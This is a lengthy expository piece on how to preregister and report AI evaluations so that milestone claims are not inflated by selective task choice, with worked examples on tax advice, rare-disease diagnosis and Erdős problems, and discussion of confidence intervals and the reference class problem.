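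The evaluator first writes down the exact claim that a success would justify, because the wording determines which tasks qualify and whether the claim is about one success or a rate. The plan then lists the qualifying tasks or gives a rule for drawing them from a named reference class. The rule has to be precise enough that two people applying it independently would get the same tasks.

The next things to specify are the metric, the pass mark, and how to treat refusals, cheating and faulty questions. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the metric matters. Using the same data, a researcher can predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts, but can explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The accuracy is so high because few posts get ten reposts,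 so "no" is nearly always right.

The rest of the plan specifies the comparison group, the model version, the harness, the number of attempts per task, the budget and the stopping rule, which says when testing ends. Without one, an evaluator can keep checking the score and stop when it is favourable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from AI systems, recommends registering the decision criteria too. For a milestone claim, that means writing down which headline each possible result would justify.

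After filing the plan, the evaluator runs the test, logs every departure from the plan with a date and a reason, and publishes all the results.

### An example: tax advice

Suppose a company hopes to announce that AI gives better tax advice than professionals. In February, it could file this plan:

| Choice | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On questions to one national tax helpline, our model gives correct answers more often than qualified advisers do |
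| Tasks | 400 questions, drawn at random from the thousands that the helpline receives in March. The first national lottery numbers in April set the random draw |
| Metric | The share of answers that two tax inspectors both mark correct, without knowing who wrote them. Refusals count as wrong |
| Pass mark | The model's share is higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Comparison group | 20 advisers with at least five years' experience, answering 20 questions each, with 30 minutes per question |
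| Model and harness | The version on public sale on 1 March, with web search and the attached instructions |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt per question, costing at most $2 |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends when every question has one answer from the model and one from an adviser. Nobody calculates a score before then |
| Publication | All 400 results by 1 June, whatever they show |

The claim is narrower than the company intended, because people who call a helpline may have simpler problems than, say, the owner of a shipping firm. The plan shows this limit before anyone has a result to defend.

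The lottery numbers prevent the company from choosing among random draws. Otherwise, if it had already run its model on all of March's questions, it could try 100 draws and keep the highest-scoring one. For a model that gets 80% right, chance gives a 400-question score a standard deviation of 2 points, so the best of 100 draws would be about 2.51 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. That is nearly enough to pass the test by itself, since the model needs a lead of about 5.5 points for the interval to exclude zero if both sides are right about 80% of the time.

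Suppose the model leads by 3 points. The company has to report that it found no clear difference. It can add that the model was much faster, as long as it says it hadn't planned to compare speed. Or suppose a change in the law leaves 12 questions without an agreed answer. The company can drop them, log the change and report the result with and without them. Dropping 12 questions can move the difference between the two sides by about 3 points at most, so readers can judge whether the change mattered.

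### From two forms to six phases

Hofman and colleagues designed one of the earlier procedures of this kind for predictive modelling, or training a program to forecast an outcome from data. Their running example is predicting who survived the Titanic. Before training, researchers fill in a form stating the question, the outcome, the data, the metric and the simpler methods they will use for comparison. After training, but before touching the test data, they fill in a second form recording the finished model, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to their original answers. Splitting the plan in two lets researchers try different kinds of model, as is normal in this field, without letting them redefine success.

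The researchers watched six doctoral students use the forms while working on a task to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several students had to be reminded to commit to a definite choice. Shortly after hearing what the forms were for, three students were asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, and they described steps that would have made the new score too optimistic, such as retuning the model and trying the same test data again. With only six students and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the forms improve results, but it suggests that people can fill them in without understanding their purpose.

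Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, extend the idea to any AI evaluation, with a protocol in six phases. In the tax example, it would work like this:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The company says why it is running the test, what would count as success and what resources it has. A company that wants an advertisement and one that wants to find its model's weak spots will probably design different tests.
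2. **Evaluation design.** It surveys the available methods, justifies its choice of helpline questions over, say, an accountancy exam, and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It sets a timetable, asks for comments and registers the plan in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** It tries the set-up on a few questions, documents any changes, and then collects and cleans all the answers.
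5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how uncertain the result is.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It files a final report alongside the original plan and explains every deviation.

The requirement to justify the choice of method addresses task selection most directly. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models, and found that developers justify their choice of benchmarks mainly by popularity. In these cards, developers say very little about whether they also ran tests that they didn't report.

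PREP-Eval allows private registration, which may help the team think but doesn't help readers who never see the plan. It also lets evaluators adjust the analysis in the fifth phase, after a first look at the data. They have to disclose the change, but readers should then treat the adjusted analysis as unplanned. There is little evidence yet of how the protocol works in practice. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, including a customer service agent and a choice between face recognition systems. Five of these fit the protocol to studies that already existed, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the protocol suits many kinds of test, but not that it reduces selective reporting.

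### Registering for a model that isn't out yet

Preregistration is most convincing when the results can't exist yet. That is usually true of a drug trial, because no patient has taken the drug, but not of a test on an AI model that is already on sale. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah tried out their proposal to register an analysis for the next eligible model to be released. They tested whether a result tuned on one model holds on the next.

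The study used two tasks with nothing to find. In one, a language model had to identify which of 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. All dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

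The researchers then acted as if they wanted to find an effect. They tried 11 configurations, varying the prompt, the randomness settings and the number of items per request. One prompt included a hint that polished wording could be a sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

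The researchers ran these tests on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 of them released before they registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and six afterwards. Each time a hack worked, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model. It failed in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. In the preregistered comparison, seven configurations had worked on the last model released before registration, and six of them failed on the first eligible model after it, Grok 4.20.

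Luck in the original successes probably explains much of this. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. The paper's full results show that 24% of all usable diary runs crossed the threshold (44 of 184), and that 27% of successful hacks did so again on the next model (12 of 44). A hack that had worked once was therefore barely more likely to cross the threshold than any other run. Rerunning the same model on new diaries might have exposed these hacks just as well. With the reviews, 12% of all usable runs crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of successful hacks on the next model, so some of the tuning seems to have carried over.

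Seven configurations are also too few for a precise estimate, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The study departed slightly from its plan by using GPT-5.4 as the last model before registration. The researchers had left that model off their registered list of earlier models, as they disclose in a footnote. If they had used GPT-5.3, the latest model on the list, five hacks would have been eligible and all five would have failed to carry over, so the change didn't inflate the failure rate.

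The method apparently doesn't hide real effects. When the researchers added a real difference to the diary data, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model.

An outside evaluator could register the tasks, harness and pass mark for a capability test, then wait for the next model to be released. This protects less against that model's developer, who has access to it long before the public does. It also protects against lucky prompts much better than against easy tasks, because a task that was easy for one model will probably be easy for the next.

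### Committing to a secret plan

A company that doesn't want its rivals to know what it is about to test can still commit to a plan by publishing the plan's cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the company publishes the string in February and the plan in June, anyone can recalculate the string to confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

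*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices reorder AI models, fixed its plan with a SHA-256 hash on 3 October 2026 and kept a dated log of later changes. It also states which work preceded the hash. For example, one group of training runs includes three from before that date and ten from after it. The mathematicians behind First Proof used a related method, releasing encrypted answers to their first ten problems.

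A rival can sometimes work out the plan from its hash. If they know that the plan follows a standard template and names one of 14 benchmarks, they can write all 14 versions, hash each one and see which hash matches the published one. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. The hash's date also has to come from someone else's records, since a company can put any date on its own website.

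A more serious problem is that a hash proves a plan existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only plan. In the earlier example, five equally good companies compete in ten categories. One of them could write ten plans, each predicting that it will come first in a different category, and publish the hashes in places where nobody will connect them. It has an 89% chance of coming first in at least one category. It can then reveal only a plan that came true, and readers will see a correct prediction with a genuine date.

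A registry can prevent this by counting each organisation's filings and making them all public by a fixed date, so that the one success appears next to the nine failures. Existing registries have partial safeguards. According to Thomas and her colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. But a company could still spread its filings over several registries, or file them under the names of different employees. The count is reliable only if companies agree to use a single registry and that registry checks who is filing.

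### Official approval and actual use

Official bodies have endorsed preregistration more than evaluators have used it. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it strictly. Evaluators should write, review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. But the step-by-step instructions don't mention preregistration.

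The network's guidance includes some parts of preregistration. Evaluators should define what they want to measure in advance, record the settings they try and discard, and adjust their prompts on questions that don't count toward the published score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of AI agents mostly to other documents, although many recent milestone claims are about agents.

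The network's document builds on AI 800-2, a draft that the US standards agency NIST released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

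Carro and colleagues report that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends preregistration as a gold standard, and that the UK's AI Security Institute already uses it. But they note that such recommendations give few details on how to preregister.

The preregistration fields in the Evaluation Cards data are all empty, but some evaluators may still preregister. Reuel and colleagues fill in most of the record automatically from published documents, and an evaluator can register a test without the benchmark's documents mentioning it.

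Researchers who study AI evaluation are more likely to register their own work. Reuel and colleagues preregistered the literature review behind Evaluation Cards. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their audit of outdated models and listed their deviations, but they say only that the registration was time-stamped before they posted the paper. A time stamp from before the analysis would have given stronger assurance.

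Conferences could make preregistration more common. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that they ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not. It also proposes that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that preregistration could become mandatory as the field matures, and compares its proposals to transparency guidelines that scientific journals refined over ten years.

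### Rehearsals, deadlines, secrets and surprises

The most obvious objection is that a plan can't prove that the evaluator hasn't already run the test. Jessica Hullman, who helped design the two forms, concedes in her post about them, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, that "it's still an honor system". A company could run 20 candidate tests in private, register the one that went best and run it again. The second run would remove any luck from the first result, but the company would still benefit from having picked an easy test.

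Carro and colleagues reply that public comment makes this harder. If reviewers require even small changes to the plan, the secret results no longer match the test. A better answer is to use tasks that the company can't have seen, such as next month's helpline questions or the problems in a new competition. An outside body can also keep the tasks private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access. It starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Developers can't rehearse on such data, though whoever picks the subjects still influences which models look good.

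Evaluators who think AI moves too fast for preregistration can write most of a plan once and reuse it with each release, because most of it doesn't depend on the model. New models can arrive quickly. In the study by Thomas and her colleagues, someone who registered a plan on a random day would typically have waited only about ten days for the next eligible model. The tax company could run the same test every March with new questions. Carro and colleagues cite the UK institute as saying that preregistration speeds up its work. Planning is harder when a model can do something entirely new, because nobody knows yet what a sensible test looks like. A small pilot on separate tasks can help.

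Secrecy needn't prevent preregistration, because evaluators can publish a hash of the plan and keep the plan itself private until the results are out. Some details should stay private even then. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold things like test questions about chemical weapons. They could still publish the number of questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts. Companies are free to hide their failures for commercial reasons, but then readers shouldn't treat the published successes as a fair sample.

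Preregistration could also discourage discoveries. One of Hofman and colleagues' students registered a method for filling gaps in the data, later decided that another was better, but kept the original because it was in the plan. Another realised that their earlier research on the behaviour of language models would have been hard to register, because they hadn't known in advance what they were looking for. Preregistration rules should not stop people from following up a surprise, or from immediately warning others about an unexpected dangerous ability.

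But evaluators can depart from a plan as long as they label what was unplanned. In the student's case, it was sensible to switch to the better method and log the change. Some discoveries hardly need a plan. OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture, for example, would be just as correct if nobody had expected it. However, a company that wants to claim its system can regularly settle famous conjectures should name the next ones before trying them.

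## Reporting results for a whole class of tasks

Preregistration fixes the tasks before a test, but many milestones aren't preregistered. A company can still attach a short statement to any success to show what else it tried. The statement needs to give the class of tasks and its size, how the company picked tasks from it, how many it tried, how many succeeded, what they cost, and where the announced success ranks in difficulty.

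### Rewriting a headline

Take an invented headline, "AI solves medical mystery that baffled doctors for 11 years". The statement behind it might look like this:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Class and size | 1,240 patients whom a rare disease clinic had examined by 1 January without reaching a diagnosis |
| Method of picking | A random draw from the clinic's files |
| Tried | 150 patients, one attempt each |
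| Succeeded | 6 diagnoses that laboratory tests confirmed (4%). Tests ruled out another 70, and the system gave no answer for the other 74 patients |
| Cost | $40 per attempt, or $1,000 per confirmed diagnosis, plus the laboratory tests |
| Difficulty | Three doctors had ranked the 150 cases beforehand. The one in the headline was the 31st easiest |

A better headline would be "AI diagnoses 6 of 150 patients who had baffled doctors". That is still impressive, since six people now have a diagnosis and $1,000 is cheap for one. But it also lets a patient with an unexplained illness see that the chance of success is about 1 in 25. More than nine in ten of the system's proposed diagnoses were wrong, which adds to the cost because the clinic has to run about 13 tests for every diagnosis it confirms.

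The cost entry needs careful wording. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the computing needed "to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as less than $2,000 for each of the ten problems, while an expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* apparently read it as the total for all ten. The readings differ by a factor of ten, and neither includes the cost of problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

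A report should use a difficulty ranking made before the test and give its source, because people and AI find different things hard. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* analysed the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond. A question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writers gave it. The 31st easiest case for doctors could therefore be among the hardest or the easiest for AI. Counting how many other AI systems solve each case would give a second ranking.

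### Two successes in 68

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (2.9%) in FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom's fixed list. If the 68 were a random sample from a very large class, what success rates in that class would fit this result?

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate on n tasks. For two successes in 68 tasks, it runs from −1.1% to 7.0%, although a success rate can't be negative. For no successes, it runs from 0% to 0%, even though 68 failures don't prove that the system can never succeed.

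The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the true rate instead of the observed one. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For two successes in 68, this is 5.46% plus or minus 4.65 points, or about 0.8% to 10%.

The other four models solved none of the 68. A system with a true success rate of p fails every time with probability (1 − p)^68, which drops to 5% when p is 4.3%. A handy shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of tasks and gives 4.4%. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%, which is higher than the 2.9% that GPT-6 Astra actually scored. (The two-sided Wilson interval is a little more cautious and goes up to 5.3%.)

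Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such formulas on simulated tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Why a curated list is different

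Bloom picked the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest, so the interval from 0.8% to 10% doesn't estimate GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Erdős problems in general, let alone on mathematics. If he had drawn them at random from the 652 open problems, two successes would have implied that the model could solve between 5 and 66 of the 652. The real number could well be higher because he picked hard problems.

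NIST distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

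For the 68 conjectures, the benchmark accuracy is much more certain than the Wilson interval suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost of every solution that GPT-6 Astra found in repeated attempts. All ten solutions to the two problems in its official score cost less than $300, and all four solutions to the other three problems it solved cost more. Another run with a $300 limit would therefore probably give two out of 68 again, or very close to it. How the model would do on other problems is still unknown and can't be calculated from a hand-picked list.

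Pollsters have the same difficulty with online panels of volunteers. Langer (2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for such a panel.

Few AI benchmarks would meet the pollsters' standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests for formatting errors in AI-written text, can properly use a Wilson interval because its 180 prompts are a random subset of a larger pool. A perfect score gives an interval from 97.9% to 100%, which applies only to that pool and not to everything users might type.

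### Estimating a missing denominator

When a company doesn't publish the denominator, outsiders can sometimes work it out. If a company announces that it leads one of a leaderboard's 24 categories, it probably had 24 chances. Similarly, every batch of First Proof has ten problems, so anyone who hears that a system solved five knows that it missed five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch, but readers would have known the denominator even if OpenAI had posted only its best proofs.

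Comparing a new announcement with earlier ones can show what is missing. If a company reported results on 20 benchmarks for its last model and on 14 of them for the next, readers have reason to ask about the other six.

Public logs of attempts give a typical success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Neel Somani used the model to solve problem 281. At the 1% to 2% success rate in the *Problem Hunting with LLMs* database, a success like this takes 50 to 100 attempts on average. The estimate is very rough for a single success, because with a 1.5% chance per attempt, the first success would come between the 4th and the 199th attempt 90% of the time.

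Somani may also have tried only one problem. But a newspaper reader needs to know how many attempts everyone made in total, because the headline would have been much the same whoever had succeeded.

OpenAI's ten results from August are a good test case. Willison noticed that the company hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success. Success rates from three other sources give three estimates of the total number of attempts:

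| Assumed success rate | Source of the rate | Attempts needed for ten solutions | Cost per solution at $2,000 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | OpenAI's October release (372 of about 4,000 problems) | 108 | $22,000 |
| 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's 68 conjectures | 340 | $68,000 |
| 1% | The lower figure from the public database | 1,000 | $200,000 |

Luck would typically raise or lower each number of attempts by about a third. OpenAI tried at least ten problems, and plausibly between 100 and 1,000 if it announced every success and one of these rates roughly applies. If it announced the best ten of 50 successes, the number of attempts would be five times as high. If $2,000 was the price of all ten solutions, the costs in the table would be a tenth as high. Even in the most favourable row, a solution costs about 11 times as much as a successful attempt.

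### No class is uniquely right

Critics can object that reporting results for a whole class only replaces the freedom to choose the task with the freedom to choose the class. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Any task belongs to many classes, and its probability of success depends on which one you use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. How likely is it that Alfred, the only Canadian scout there, got in without paying? The answer is 99% if he counts as one of the crowd, 33% if he counts as a Canadian and 10% if he counts as a scout. (As it happens, these particular numbers settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people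 did, so at least one Canadian scout must have paid, and Alfred was the only one.)

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. That is sensible, but as classes get narrower, they soon have too little data. Seven of Bloom's conjectures concern Sidon sets, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of them. Even if the seven had been a random sample of such problems, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

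Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as frequentism. He proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that a claim about Alfred has one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is Canadian. A reporting statement makes its result conditional in the same way by naming the class of tasks. Hájek concedes that it remains unclear which of these probabilities should guide our beliefs, and readers of a milestone claim have the same difficulty.

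A company can report a higher success rate by choosing the class of tasks after seeing the results. Suppose three of the six patients whom the AI diagnosed were among the 12 children in the sample with metabolic symptoms. The company could truthfully report a success rate of 25% for such children. Two traits define that group, and if the clinic's files record 20 traits for each patient, the company can choose from 190 pairs. The AI will probably have a high success rate for a few of them by luck.

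### Limiting the choice of class

One remedy is to report nested classes together. The company could give the rate for all patients (6 of 150, or 4%), for children (say, 4 of 45, or 9%) and for children with metabolic symptoms (3 of 12, or 25%). Readers can then see how much the result depends on the class. But the last rate has a Wilson interval from 9% to 53%, which doesn't account for the company having searched for a flattering group.

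A class of tasks defined by outsiders is harder to manipulate, but it may not be representative of other tasks. Google DeepMind's agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public collection. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this set depended on which statements volunteers had happened to translate into formal language. Companies can also choose which outsider's class to cite.

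Random draws stop a company from picking favourable tasks within a class, but they require a list to draw from. The clinic can draw from its files, but nobody has a complete list of open problems in physics. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, similarly points out that in surveys of volunteers, it isn't clear what leaving someone out would mean without a list of the population.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a system completes 80 of 100 one-hour tasks and 5 of 20 twenty-hour tasks. It completes 71% of the tasks (85 of 120) but only 36% of the work by hours (180 of 500). Reporting both rates is better than arguing about which is correct. If a claim holds under every reasonable weighting, the choice of weighting hardly matters. Someone still has to decide which weightings are reasonable, and OPRE mentions a related worry that people could manipulate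 survey weights to change the estimates.

Roth and Tolbert offer a more optimistic reply for when people make many predictions. Suppose one forecaster uses the broad class and gives every child with metabolic symptoms a 4% chance of a correct diagnosis, while another uses the narrow class and says 25%. If the company tries the system on 100 more of these children, the forecasters will expect 4 and 25 successes, so at least one of them will be badly wrong. If two sets of predictions disagree widely about many cases, they can't both keep fitting the evidence. Roth and Tolbert accept that this doesn't solve the problem for an individual case. Many milestone claims are about one famous problem, and the system can't be tested on 100 more like it.

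The objection is therefore right that the company keeps some freedom in choosing the class. But a reader who knows the class can dispute that choice or ask for the success rate in another class, which is impossible when the company reports only a success.

### When AI uses up the easy tasks

A class of unsolved problems gets harder when AI solves the easy ones, just as open software issues do. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

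A better model can score lower than an earlier one if easy problems have been removed from the pool. Suppose a class has 40 easy problems and 60 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a score of 42%. If evaluators then remove the solved problems, 4 easy and 54 hard ones remain. A new model that solves 95% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones would score about 25% on the remaining 58 problems, though it would have scored 50% on the original 100.

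Evaluators can keep the original class, as the Remote Labor Index does with its 240 projects. If the problems are public, however, later models may have seen the solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the remaining set. This keeps the comparison fair, but a score of 3% becomes a greater achievement each time the set shrinks. Evaluators should therefore publish the size of the remaining set and the number of problems that AI has already solved.

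Drawing new tasks every year also avoids memorized answers, but the mix of new tasks can change. If patients with simpler rare diseases start getting correct diagnoses from a chatbot at home, the clinic will see mostly harder cases. The AI's success rate there could fall even as it helps more people.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, while 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Questions that are easy to score can have unusual features that aren't obvious. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

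Benchmarks in research mathematics have a similar bias. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two earlier benchmarks of open problems that accept only answers a computer can check directly, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Bloom's list includes such problems by requiring proofs in Lean, but it still can't test whether AI finds good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it.

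The tasks that are easy to score may also be the ones on which AI improves fastest. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that progress has been rapid in parts of mathematics and computation partly because results there are easy to check, while open-ended theory still takes a lot of work to verify. Tao adds that the AI industry has a financial incentive to pursue results that are easy to quote and benchmark. Solving problems used to be a good sign of progress towards other goals of mathematics, such as understanding, but he warns that it may not be once companies optimize for it.

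An evaluator can at least report how much of the class went unscored. Suppose a computer can check 30 of 100 tasks and the system passes 24 of them. The pass rate is 80% for those 30, but the rate for the whole class could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the other 70. Paying experts to mark a random 20 of the 70 would narrow that range a lot. If the system passed five of the 20, the estimate for the whole class would be about 42%, with a range of roughly 32% to 57%.
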